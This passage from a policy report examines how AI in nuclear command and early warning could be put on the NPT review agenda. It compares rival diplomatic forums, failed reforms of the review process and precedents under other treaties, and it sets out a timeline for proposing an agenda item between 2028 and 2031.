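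Rand's model for a forum devoted to AI is the talks on autonomous weapons, which a group of government experts has led since 2017. The group met for ten days in 2025. By then, Bruun and colleagues found, most states supported the term "context-appropriate human control and judgment", but states still disagreed on whether international law already requires such control. The talks had brought most states closer to agreement on wording, which NPT delegates have not managed for nuclear command.

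UN talks on autonomous weapons had not produced a treaty by November 2026, when governments agreed to continue them and aim to develop regulations by 2028, according to Arab News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Russian opposition weakened the outcome. Experts and regular meetings can make a discussion better informed, but where decisions need consensus, a determined opponent can block agreement in a dedicated forum just as it can under the NPT.

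### Talks among the nuclear-armed states

Russia has in effect asked for the subject of AI and nuclear weapons to go to the nuclear-armed states, but it refuses to pursue risk reduction in the P5 process, the main forum where five of them meet. That forum should suit Russia better than the treaty review, since the five could discuss false alarms or the reliability of warning software without the 186 other parties listening. The United States has tried to raise AI there, but this has led to no known joint pledge.

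Talks between the United States and China need only two governments to agree, and they produced the 2024 statement on human control. ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026) describes a September 2026 proposal for the two countries to set up an alert system for AI safety problems that could threaten national security. Such a system could be useful within hours of a problem, while an NPT meeting might be years away. But it would not cover Russia, and other governments would have no say in what the two sides told each other.

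All five nuclear-weapon states have helped fund a centre on AI, peace and security that UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, set up in the summer of 2026. It planned to launch a forum on military AI in October for governments, companies and researchers. ABC News found UNIDIR's director, Robin Geiss, vague about what the forum would do. The funding suggests that the five see some value in technical discussion, but discussion is a much smaller step than accepting limits.

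The Conference on Disarmament in Geneva has the best membership, since its 65 members include all nine nuclear-armed states. The General Assembly regards it as the only permanent multilateral forum for negotiating disarmament treaties. But it also works by consensus, and it has not completed a treaty since the negotiations on the nuclear test ban ended in 1996. During the 2025 debate, Mexico regretted that the conference still could not begin new negotiations, and the United Kingdom was still calling for talks there on a ban on producing fissile material for weapons. UNODA's files for the 2026 session list Assembly resolution 80/58, so members could raise military AI. However, they have failed for decades to start talks on fissile material, and they seem unlikely to move faster on AI.

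### Agreement without the nuclear-armed states

The parties to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which bans the weapons outright, did reach agreement on AI. On 4 December 2026, at the end of the treaty's first Review Conference, they called on nuclear-armed states to ensure human control. They also warned that AI and other new technologies in command and early warning systems "could elevate the risks associated with nuclear weapons". All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the meeting, according to the Los Angeles Times article *U.N. weapons conference, warning of AI use, urges nuclear nations to ensure human control*.

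The treaty's 75 parties attended, along with 26 states that have signed but not ratified it and 46 observers. That made 147 states, more than the 130 or so at the NPT conference in May, but none of the 147 could carry out the request on AI.

That helps to explain why they could agree on it. A call for human control requires no action from a government that has no nuclear weapons. When the same parties discussed an international trust fund for the victims of nuclear tests, which would need money, they postponed the decision and promised to work towards setting up the fund.

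Melissa Parke, who leads the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, argued that the conference had influenced the nuclear powers even though they stayed away. She noted that the United Kingdom had just opened an inquiry into its nuclear test veterans and that France had widened compensation for test victims. The timing is consistent with her claim, but both governments had domestic reasons to act, and neither step concerned AI. The declaration may still be useful as a record of what 75 governments want, which they can quote at the next NPT session.

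The table sets out how the forums compare.

| Forum | Nuclear-armed states taking part | What it can do | How it decides | Pace | Result on AI and nuclear weapons by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPT review process | The five; North Korea's status is disputed | Review the treaty, agree on political commitments | Consensus in practice | Normally meets in four years out of five | No agreed text |
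| UN General Assembly | All nine | Make recommendations, call meetings | Majority vote | Every year | Resolution 80/23, without a vote in favour from any of the nine |
| Geneva exchanges | Open to all nine | Exchange views | No decisions | One meeting, June 2026 | No negotiated text planned |
| Military AI summits | Varies | Publish principles | Each state chooses whether to endorse | 2023, 2024, 2026 | 63 states for human control in 2024, by South Korea's count |
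| P5 process | The five | Joint statements, private talks | All five must agree | Irregular | No known joint pledge |
| US-China talks | Two | Whatever both accept | Both must agree | Depends on relations | The 2024 statement; a proposed alert system |
| Conference on Disarmament | All nine | Negotiate treaties | Consensus | Every year | No negotiations on AI |
| Prohibition treaty meetings | None | Set policy for its parties, appeal to others | Agreement among its parties | First Review Conference in 2026 | A call for human control |

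Across these forums, the most demanding texts have the least support from the governments they address. The NPT includes enough nuclear-armed states to make agreement hard, but not all the states whose behaviour matters.

### Whom the NPT leaves out

India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty, and North Korea says it has left. An NPT commitment to human control would not apply to any of them in practice, even if all five nuclear-weapon states accepted it.

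In the 2025 debate of the General Assembly's First Committee, Pakistan called the NPT "inherently unequal and discriminatory" and said that the conclusions of its review conferences do not bind it. India said there was "no question" of its joining as a non-nuclear-weapon state. North Korea described its status as a nuclear-weapon state as irreversible. But all three were there to explain their positions, which is an advantage of the General Assembly over the NPT.

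India's position shows a benefit of the General Assembly's wider membership. India abstained on resolution 80/23 but endorsed the principle of human decision a year later in the same committee. ORF's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), from an Indian think tank, finds little sign that India will automate its nuclear command in the short to medium term, so the principle probably constrains it little now. That is a good reason to ask for a firmer promise early. NPT delegates cannot negotiate one with India, which is outside the treaty, even though warning times in South Asia are among the shortest.

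The absence of some nuclear-armed states is a stronger reason not to rely on NPT meetings alone than not to discuss AI at them. The five nuclear-armed states in the treaty have most of the world's nuclear weapons and, unlike India and Pakistan, are accountable for a duty under Article VI.

### Does a five-year cycle matter?

The NPT also looks slow for a technology whose capabilities change within months. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, three months after that year's Review Conference ended. By the next conference, armed forces were already discussing the use of similar models for planning and intelligence.

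Other forums moved much faster than the NPT review process in 2026. In the 28 weeks between the end of the NPT conference on 22 May and the declaration of 4 December, governments held the Geneva exchanges, UNIDIR opened its centre, the proposal for a US-China alert system appeared, and the First Committee held its annual debate. The NPT parties will not hold their next preparatory session until 2028.

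Although the review cycle lasts five years, the parties will meet every year from 2028 to 2031 and can discuss new developments at each session. Only the outcome document has to wait for the Review Conference. The length of the cycle is therefore less of an obstacle than the parties' failure to agree at the end of it.

Frequent meetings do not guarantee progress either. In October 2026 the First Committee adopted a Japanese-led resolution on abolishing nuclear weapons by 150 votes to 7, with 25 abstentions. It was the 33rd year in a row that the Assembly had backed such a text, according to Jiji Press's *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026). Annual votes can also record a retreat, as they did when the United States reversed course on military AI.

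Supporters of NPT action can reply that a principle such as human control goes out of date slowly. A requirement that people decide on nuclear use would probably make as much sense in 2031 as in 2026. In 80/23 the Assembly cited a paragraph on preventing nuclear war that it had adopted in 1978, without needing to update it for AI. The 1979 training tape and Petrov's false alarm still illustrate the danger well, although the computers involved are obsolete.

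Applying that sentence is harder because the systems keep changing. Suppose a warning centre used AI for two steps in 2026 and ten in 2031. If its government had promised human control over every action critical to "informing" a decision, officials might have to show that people were involved in eight more steps under the same promise. Geiss makes the related point that AI is entering so many functions, including early warning, that it is difficult to tell when people are losing control.

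The parties could reasonably agree on a principle at a Review Conference and leave technical standards to a body that meets more often. They would still need a way to check whether governments were following the principle as their software changed.

### Could the review process take note of work done elsewhere?

In diplomatic language, to "take note" of something means to acknowledge it without necessarily approving it. The Assembly took note of the American-Chinese statement in resolution 80/23. NPT parties could do the same with the Geneva exchanges or a summit text. This would avoid repeating the whole debate and spare small delegations another set of meetings.

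Information already passes between the forums. The NPT Briefing Book's *80th Session of the UN General Assembly* (2026) reprints the operative paragraphs of resolution 80/23, so delegates had access to the text. The Japanese-led resolution refers to the failure of the 2026 NPT conference and calls on the nuclear-weapon states to fulfil their disarmament obligations.

Taking note of 80/23 could be difficult, however, because four of the five nuclear-weapon states voted against it, and any of them could refuse to have it named in an outcome document. Even a reference to their own statements might not survive, since Viet's draft paragraph welcoming those statements was dropped with the rest of the language on human control. A neutral mention of "discussions in other forums" would be more acceptable, but delegates would learn almost nothing from it about what governments had promised.

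States can also borrow selectively. In the 2025 debate, Austria complained that Japan's resolution, presented as reflecting earlier NPT negotiations, left out the progress delegates had made on the humanitarian consequences of nuclear weapons. If a group of states chose which AI texts the NPT should acknowledge, others might suspect it of picking only the convenient ones.

The nuclear-weapon states may also refuse to recognise work done without them. In 2025 the Assembly voted 170 to 2 to create a group of scientific and technical experts on disarmament verification. Russia said beforehand that it would not take part and would not recognise the authority of anything the group wrote without Russian experts. An Assembly group on AI in nuclear command could get the same response, and NPT delegates who cited its findings would then face the original dispute again.

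Sharing the work would therefore be more useful with a body in which the nuclear-weapon states are already involved. UNIDIR's centre, which all five have helped to fund, could examine what counts as human control in a warning system and publish the competing definitions. NPT delegates could then ask each of the five which definition its system meets. This would take some meeting time, but much less than if they first had to argue over the terms.

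## What form could a place on the agenda take, and who would have to agree?

Delegates can ask the five nuclear-weapon states what they mean by human control without a standing agenda item. They could put the question in a joint statement, raise it when they discuss national reports, or set aside an afternoon for it. A willing group can do some of these by itself, but others need the consent of every party, and a standing item would need that consent again in each review cycle.

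### The options compared

| Form | Decision needed | Who could block it | Cost in time and expertise | What it would produce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint statement | Agreement among its sponsors | Nobody outside the group | A few minutes of speaking time and a good drafter | A list of supporters and wording to reuse |
| Agreed paragraph | Adoption of the whole outcome document | Any party | A share of several weeks' negotiation | A political commitment |
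| Question on AI in the nuclear-weapon states' reports | None if a state answers voluntarily; consensus for a common form or a set discussion | Any party could block the form, and each of the five could decline to answer | Little meeting time, but some expertise to judge the answers | Written answers that others can compare |
| Reserved time at a preparatory session | Agreement on that session's timetable | Any party | About three hours a session | A discussion, with no promise of another |
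| Subsidiary body | A Main Committee's decision at the Review Conference | Any party | Two or three private meetings | Possibly a text for the Main Committee |
| Science and technology working group (Williams) | Agreement among its members | Nobody, unless it wants an official mandate | No conference time; experts from each member | Papers on risks, remedies and benefits |
| Independent expert group (Alvira) | A host and a source of money | Nobody, though governments can ignore it | No conference time; paid researchers | Research open to every government |
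| Mandate to assess science and technology (Alvira) | Consensus of the parties | Any party | Staff, experts and regular meeting time | Assessments for the parties to debate |
| Standing item | Adoption of each cycle's agendas | Any party, in every cycle | A meeting at every session, and preparation for it | A guaranteed discussion, but no guaranteed text |

"Any party" reflects the habit of deciding by consensus, although the written rules would let a majority settle a timetable. The options in the table are ordered roughly by how much organizing they require, from least to most, rather than by political difficulty. Williams's working group would need its own experts and meetings, but a handful of governments could form it at any time. Reserving one afternoon would take far less organizing, but a single government could block it.

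### What a willing group could start

Williams's first recommendation in 2024 was that all the parties acknowledge the challenges emerging technologies pose to carrying out the treaty. She thought a joint statement by a diverse group, or a series of national statements, would be enough to start with. Such statements can attract wide support. In 2025 Japan spoke for 94 parties on disarmament education, in a text that King's College London reprints, and the 2026 statement had 116 supporters, according to the United Nations account of that year's conference. Viet's last draft still mentioned education, in weaker terms, after he had cut human control. The wide support may have helped, but hardly anyone opposes education, so a statement on AI might do less well.

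Sponsors would be easy to find. Thailand, for example, warned the 2025 preparatory session about the convergence of AI, cyber and space technologies with nuclear command and delivery systems, and Alvira quotes its request for a "coordinated, comprehensive strategy". The sponsors would have more trouble with the wording. A statement that AI "affects" the treaty could attract a hundred signatures and still give the nuclear-weapon states no new information.

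Williams's working group, led jointly by a nuclear-weapon state and a non-nuclear-weapon state, would go further. Its tasks would be to understand the risks of emerging technologies, find ways to reduce the risks of nuclear use, and identify beneficial applications. She took the British-Norwegian work on verification as a model and suggested that the United Kingdom and Mexico, or the United States and South Africa, could lead the group.

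Both pairings now look harder to arrange. Mexico sponsored the 2025 General Assembly resolution on AI in nuclear command, and the United Kingdom voted against it. Relations between the United States and South Africa have deteriorated badly since early 2025. Still, a joint paper from two governments that disagree could be more useful than one from two friendly governments, because it would show how much both sides can accept.

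The main weakness is that Russia and China could stay out. Russia has already refused to recognise the findings of another expert group that it declined to join. Williams also thought existing forums could be used, such as Creating an Environment for Nuclear Disarmament, a dialogue launched by the United States that already had a subgroup on emerging technologies. Its members could report on how particular technologies affect their own treaty obligations.

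Alvira's independent expert group would consist of technical experts from universities and civil society, and UNIDIR could host its discussions. Her assessment mandate is separate and would belong to the review process itself.

The independent group could begin work as soon as it had funding. Under the mandate, the parties would have to agree on who appoints the assessors, who pays them, and whether a government can contest a finding before publication. Alvira leaves these questions open. A nuclear-weapon state would find an official assessment harder to ignore than an academic one, so it would have more reason to block the mandate.

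### A question in the national reports

National reports are a promising place for questions about AI. The American, French and Russian reports for the 2026 conference already covered human control or judgment, but their wording is hard to compare.

It would help if delegates asked a common question, such as "Does your commitment to human control cover the information leaders receive before a decision, as well as the decision itself?" A government could answer that without revealing how its systems work. It would be much less likely to say which steps in its warning system use AI, or what independent evidence its duty officers see, although those answers would tell other parties more about the danger of false alarms.

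Several proposals for a standard reporting form already exist. The chair of the 2023 working group recommended a form that would have asked for measures against "unintended, unauthorized or accidental use", and a question about warning software would fit there without a new heading. In March 2026, 12 states including Australia, Germany, Japan, Mexico and Nigeria asked for a standard form and for reports from the nuclear-weapon states at least twice per review cycle. Their working paper, the Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Initiative's *Recommendations for consideration by the 2026 Review Conference of the Parties* (2026), also listed "potentially disruptive new technologies" among the sources of risk but did not name AI.

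A form only collects written answers, so delegates also need time to question governments whose answers are vague. They have been trying to get that time since 2023.

### Three attempts to reform the review process

The 2022 Review Conference set up a working group on strengthening the review process, which met in Vienna for five days in July 2023. Its chair issued 26 recommendations on his own authority. Harold Agyeman, who chaired the 2025 preparatory session, revised the ideas in a paper that April and put forward a draft decision in May. Viet included a version in his drafts the following year. The proposal for questioning the nuclear-weapon states changed each time:

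| Text | Where the discussion would take place | Questions | Fate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working group chair's paper, August 2023 | Two meetings of the second preparatory session and one of Main Committee I | Interactive; written questions due a month ahead | Remained a working paper |
| Agyeman's paper, April 2025 | A subsidiary body of Main Committee I | Interactive; states could send questions ahead | Led to a draft decision that the parties did not adopt |
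| Rev. 3, 21 May 2026 | A plenary session for each of the five at Review Conferences | Interactive; UNODA would collect and circulate questions | Replaced by CRP.4 |
| CRP.4, 22 May 2026 | A "private plenary", in the next cycle only | No requirement for interactive discussion | Never put to the conference |

Elbahtimy considered the Rev. 3 version the most concrete part of that draft, and noted that the five had been reluctant to accept such a procedure. The procedure would have suited supporters of an AI discussion very well, because any party could have submitted a question about AI without anyone first having to agree that AI belonged on the agenda. The five discussions would have lasted three hours each, or 15 hours in total, and AI would have been one subject among many.

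The final version kept only part of this. Elbahtimy thought that "private plenary" probably meant excluding international organisations and civil society. Delegates might still have asked about AI, but outsiders could not have compared the answers with what the same governments said elsewhere. InDepthNews (2026) adds that the redrafting removed a requirement for "equal" transparency among the nuclear-weapon states, so one of them could have said much less than another.

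The 2023 paper also suggested giving one meeting in each cluster of a preparatory session to a structured discussion of a specific topic, chosen after consultations. This would have suited AI, because supporters could have proposed it for a single meeting in 2029 and another topic could have replaced it in 2030. Agyeman's April paper left this idea out, though he did suggest a "rolling agenda", under which delegates move to the next subject as soon as they finish one. That would save time, but a small delegation might not know in advance when AI would come up.

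These reforms had wide support but still failed, largely because the parties linked them to other issues. Kuramitsu and colleagues reported that the reforms' failure in 2025 also ended work on the recommendations. In 2026, the dispute over Iran caused the reforms to fail.

On the last day, the American delegation tried to save the reforms by moving paragraphs 37 to 43 of the draft into a separate decision. Japan agreed, but Russia rejected the move and China objected to taking one part out of a package. An AI item would be safer as a separate proposal at the start of a cycle than as part of a package at the end. Opponents could still link it to something else, but they would have fewer unfinished disputes to choose from.

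### How other subjects won meeting time

In 2000 the parties gave general permission for reserved time at preparatory sessions, and they have changed its use since. Between 2007 and 2009, the third specific bloc named Article X, which covers withdrawal from the treaty, because North Korea had announced its withdrawal in 2003 and many parties wanted to discuss how to respond. From 2012 the bloc covered peaceful uses instead. Supporters of an AI discussion could cite this precedent to ask for a change to an existing bloc, which would be easier to fit in than adding a seventh share to the schedule.

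Reserved time has kept subjects under discussion without resolving them. The parties have discussed security assurances in every recent cycle, but there is still no treaty open to all non-nuclear-weapon states that guarantees they will not face nuclear attack. Reserved time on the Middle East achieved somewhat more. In 2010 the parties agreed to hold a conference in 2012 on a zone free of weapons of mass destruction in the region. The organisers postponed it and it never took place, so Arab states turned to the General Assembly. The Assembly has sponsored annual meetings on the zone since 2019, but Israel has not attended them.

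Subsidiary bodies have a mixed record too. Under rule 34, a Main Committee may create one for "focused consideration of specific issues relevant to the Treaty", and AI would easily meet that description. In 2000 a subsidiary body on disarmament helped delegates agree on 13 practical steps, although the New Agenda Coalition and the nuclear-weapon states settled much of the agreement in direct talks. In 2026 another body spent three meetings on strengthening the review process, but the parties adopted nothing on it.

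A subsidiary body seems most useful when a few governments are already close to a deal. The American, Chinese and Russian wordings on AI probably still differ too much to reconcile in two or three meetings.

### Science bodies and expert groups under other treaties

The parties to the Biological Weapons Convention tried a standing item on developments in science and technology at their annual meetings from 2012 to 2015, with a narrower topic each year. In 2012, for instance, delegates discussed techniques such as faster DNA sequencing. The item gave governments a regular reason to bring scientists, and the changing topics kept the discussion manageable. But the meetings could not take decisions on what the scientists reported, and the 2016 Review Conference could not agree on a full programme to follow. In 2022 the parties agreed to work towards a permanent mechanism for reviewing science.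 Negotiators came close to agreeing on a design in December 2024 but failed.

This is the nearest precedent for an AI item, and it supports both sides. States that work by consensus can accept a standing item on technology and discuss it sensibly for four years, but they can also let it lapse.

The Chemical Weapons Convention has a stronger arrangement. Its text provides for a Scientific Advisory Board, whose 25 independent experts advise the head of the organisation that carries out the convention. The board has studied chemicals that act on the central nervous system. In 2021 the member states decided by vote, despite Russia's opposition, that using aerosols of these chemicals for law enforcement was inconsistent with the convention.

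An NPT board would have neither of those advantages. The NPT has no organisation of its own, so it is unclear whom a board would advise. The IAEA does not oversee disarmament, and UNODA only provides the secretariat for meetings. The 2023 working group's chair proposed making UNODA the permanent secretariat, which would at least give a scientific board somewhere to send its reports. The parties would still have to agree unanimously before acting on those reports.

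The parties to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons set up a Scientific Advisory Group of up to 15 people at their first meeting in 2022. The group recommended a United Nations study of the effects of nuclear war, and in 2024 the General Assembly created a panel to conduct it. France, Russia and the United Kingdom voted against the panel. Two years later, the Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Initiative asked the NPT conference to note the panel's work, although several of the Initiative's members rely on American nuclear protection. A scientific group can therefore start work that other NPT parties take up, even if the nuclear-armed states shun the group.

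Talks on autonomous weapons grew more slowly. In 2013, the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed to hold one informal meeting of experts. They held it in 2014, held another in each of the next two years, and turned the meetings into a formal expert group at their 2016 Review Conference. In 2019, the group adopted 11 guiding principles, including that humans remain responsible for decisions to use such weapons, but it has still not produced a treaty.

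Every step in that process needed consensus, and each was small enough for sceptical governments to accept. NPT parties could copy the first step by asking for one expert meeting on AI. But as the later steps suggest, a government that keeps agreeing to more talks may never have to accept a rule.

### What would the item say?

A supporter of an AI item would eventually have to write a title for it. Here is a sample that tries to include everyone's interests:

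*Implications of artificial intelligence for the implementation of the Treaty, including human control over nuclear weapons and the use of artificial intelligence in safeguards and peaceful uses.*

Governments could object to almost any wording of the item's title. Russia could object that "artificial intelligence" has no agreed definition. Governments more worried about cyberattacks might prefer "emerging technologies", which would also cover hypersonic missiles and 3D printing. The African Group might want "risks" instead of "implications", while El Salvador would want the title to mention opportunities.

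"Human control over nuclear weapons" would probably be the hardest phrase to agree on. Nuclear-weapon states might insist on the narrower "decisions to use nuclear weapons", which would leave out the early-warning software that many non-nuclear-weapon states worry about most. The sample avoids the word "meaningful", which China objected to in 2025, but Russia called the whole reference to human control unnecessary in 2026.

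The end of the title raises different objections. Iran and others might see "safeguards" as an attempt to tighten inspections. A developing country could use "peaceful uses" to complain about restrictions on exports of advanced chips, which the United States would not want to debate under Article IV.

Supporters could shorten the title to "Artificial intelligence and the Treaty". That would remove most of the objections, but delegates would have the same argument when a chair tried to choose the topic for the first meeting. A better title might be "Scientific and technological developments affecting the operation and purpose of the Treaty". The parties accepted most of those words in 2000, so a government would have to explain why it now objected to them. This title would not guarantee a discussion of AI, though AI would be an obvious first topic.

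These arguments can delay a meeting's work. In 2005, delegates did not adopt the Review Conference's agenda until the second week, mainly because they disagreed over how it should refer to earlier commitments. At the 2007 preparatory session, Iran objected to a phrase about the need for "full compliance" with the treaty, which it feared others would use against it. The parties again adopted the agenda only in the second week, after agreeing that the phrase meant compliance with all the treaty's provisions, including those on disarmament.

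The 2007 solution could work for AI. The parties might adopt a short title and a statement that the item does not commit them to negotiate anything. Sceptical governments would concede very little by accepting this, and supporters would get the meeting they want.

### From Vienna in 2028 to New York in 2031

The parties fixed the timetable for the next cycle on the last day of the 2026 conference, according to the United Nations transcript. If they follow the practice of the last cycle, supporters of an AI item would have to get it onto two agendas, first the one for all three preparatory sessions, which the parties would adopt in Vienna, and then the one for the Review Conference, which they would draft in 2030.

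| When | What the parties would normally decide | What supporters would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 to June 2028 | Nothing formal, since there is no NPT meeting | Agree on a title, find sponsors from several regions, consult the nuclear-weapon states and the incoming chair |
| Vienna, 10 to 21 July 2028 | The agenda for all three sessions; the timetable for this one | Propose the item before the session opens and get it adopted on the first day |
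| Geneva, 2029 | The session's timetable | Hold a focused discussion, record it in a paper, test wording for a later commitment |
| New York, 2030 | The draft agenda for the Review Conference and the committee for each item; recommendations | Get the item into the draft and assign it to a committee |
| New York, 2031 | The conference agenda, subsidiary bodies and, if possible, an outcome document | Defend the item, and seek a commitment to keep it in the next cycle |
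| First session of the next cycle, probably 2033 | A new agenda | Get the item adopted again |

Most of the work would come before the session in Vienna. Written proposals normally have to circulate in all six languages for at least 24 hours before delegates decide on them, so a proposal made on the opening morning would delay the session or fail. The choice of chair also matters. In the last cycle, a Western diplomat chaired the first session, an Eastern European the second, and a diplomat from the Non-Aligned Movement the third. The movement also nominated the conference President. If the parties repeat that rotation, a Western chair will handle the first session's agenda and a non-aligned chair will handle the draft agenda for 2031. The non-aligned chair might be more willing to press for the item, because the movement has endorsed human control.

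Suppose that 40 governments submit the short title in May 2028, and by July only Russia still objects. The sponsors could insist and risk losing several days, as happened in 2007. They would probably do better to withdraw the title in return for a three-hour meeting on AI. The old agenda would allow this meeting, because item 6 already covered "specific matters of substance" related to carrying out the treaty. Russia could also block the meeting, but it would then be opposing a discussion that left the agenda unchanged.

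If the parties adopt the item in Vienna, it should be fairly safe from removal until 2030. Under rule 27 of the conference's rules, which the preparatory sessions fall back on when consensus fails, the parties can reconsider a proposal adopted by consensus only if they all agree. A government that accepted the item in Vienna could not remove it alone in Geneva, though it could still dispute how much time the item received.

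Geneva would be the best place for a detailed discussion because UNIDIR is based there and many delegations have specialists in the city who follow military AI. The chair could ask the nuclear-weapon states to answer the question about information behind a decision, and invite technical experts to explain why the difference matters. By then a working group on Williams's model could have been meeting for a year or more and have a first paper ready.

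Supporters would need to keep their own record of the results, because a few objectors can keep even a Chair's summary out of the official documents. Iran did this in 2023 with support from Russia and Syria, according to WILPF (2026). Since 2017 most chairs have also issued a short paper of "reflections", but none of the 12 points in the 2024 paper was about AI. A working paper from the sponsors, with the nuclear-weapon states' answers attached, would be safer because it would need no one else's approval.

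At the 2030 session, supporters would have to decide where AI belongs in the Review Conference. Discussion under item 16(a) would mostly be about nuclear command and control. A separate lettered part of item 16 could also cover safeguards and peaceful uses, but the parties would have to assign it to one committee or divide it among three. Both earlier reform papers recommended that the last preparatory session also choose the topics of the subsidiary bodies. If the parties adopted that practice, 2030 would also be the deadline for requesting a subsidiary body on AI.

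The 2031 conference would adopt its agenda at the start, so it could discuss AI even if it later failed to agree on an outcome document. But without such a document or a separate decision, the item would not automatically carry over into the next cycle. The parties would start again from the previous agenda, and one objection could remove AI from it. Even if every step went well, supporters could not show until about 2033 that they had won a standing item.
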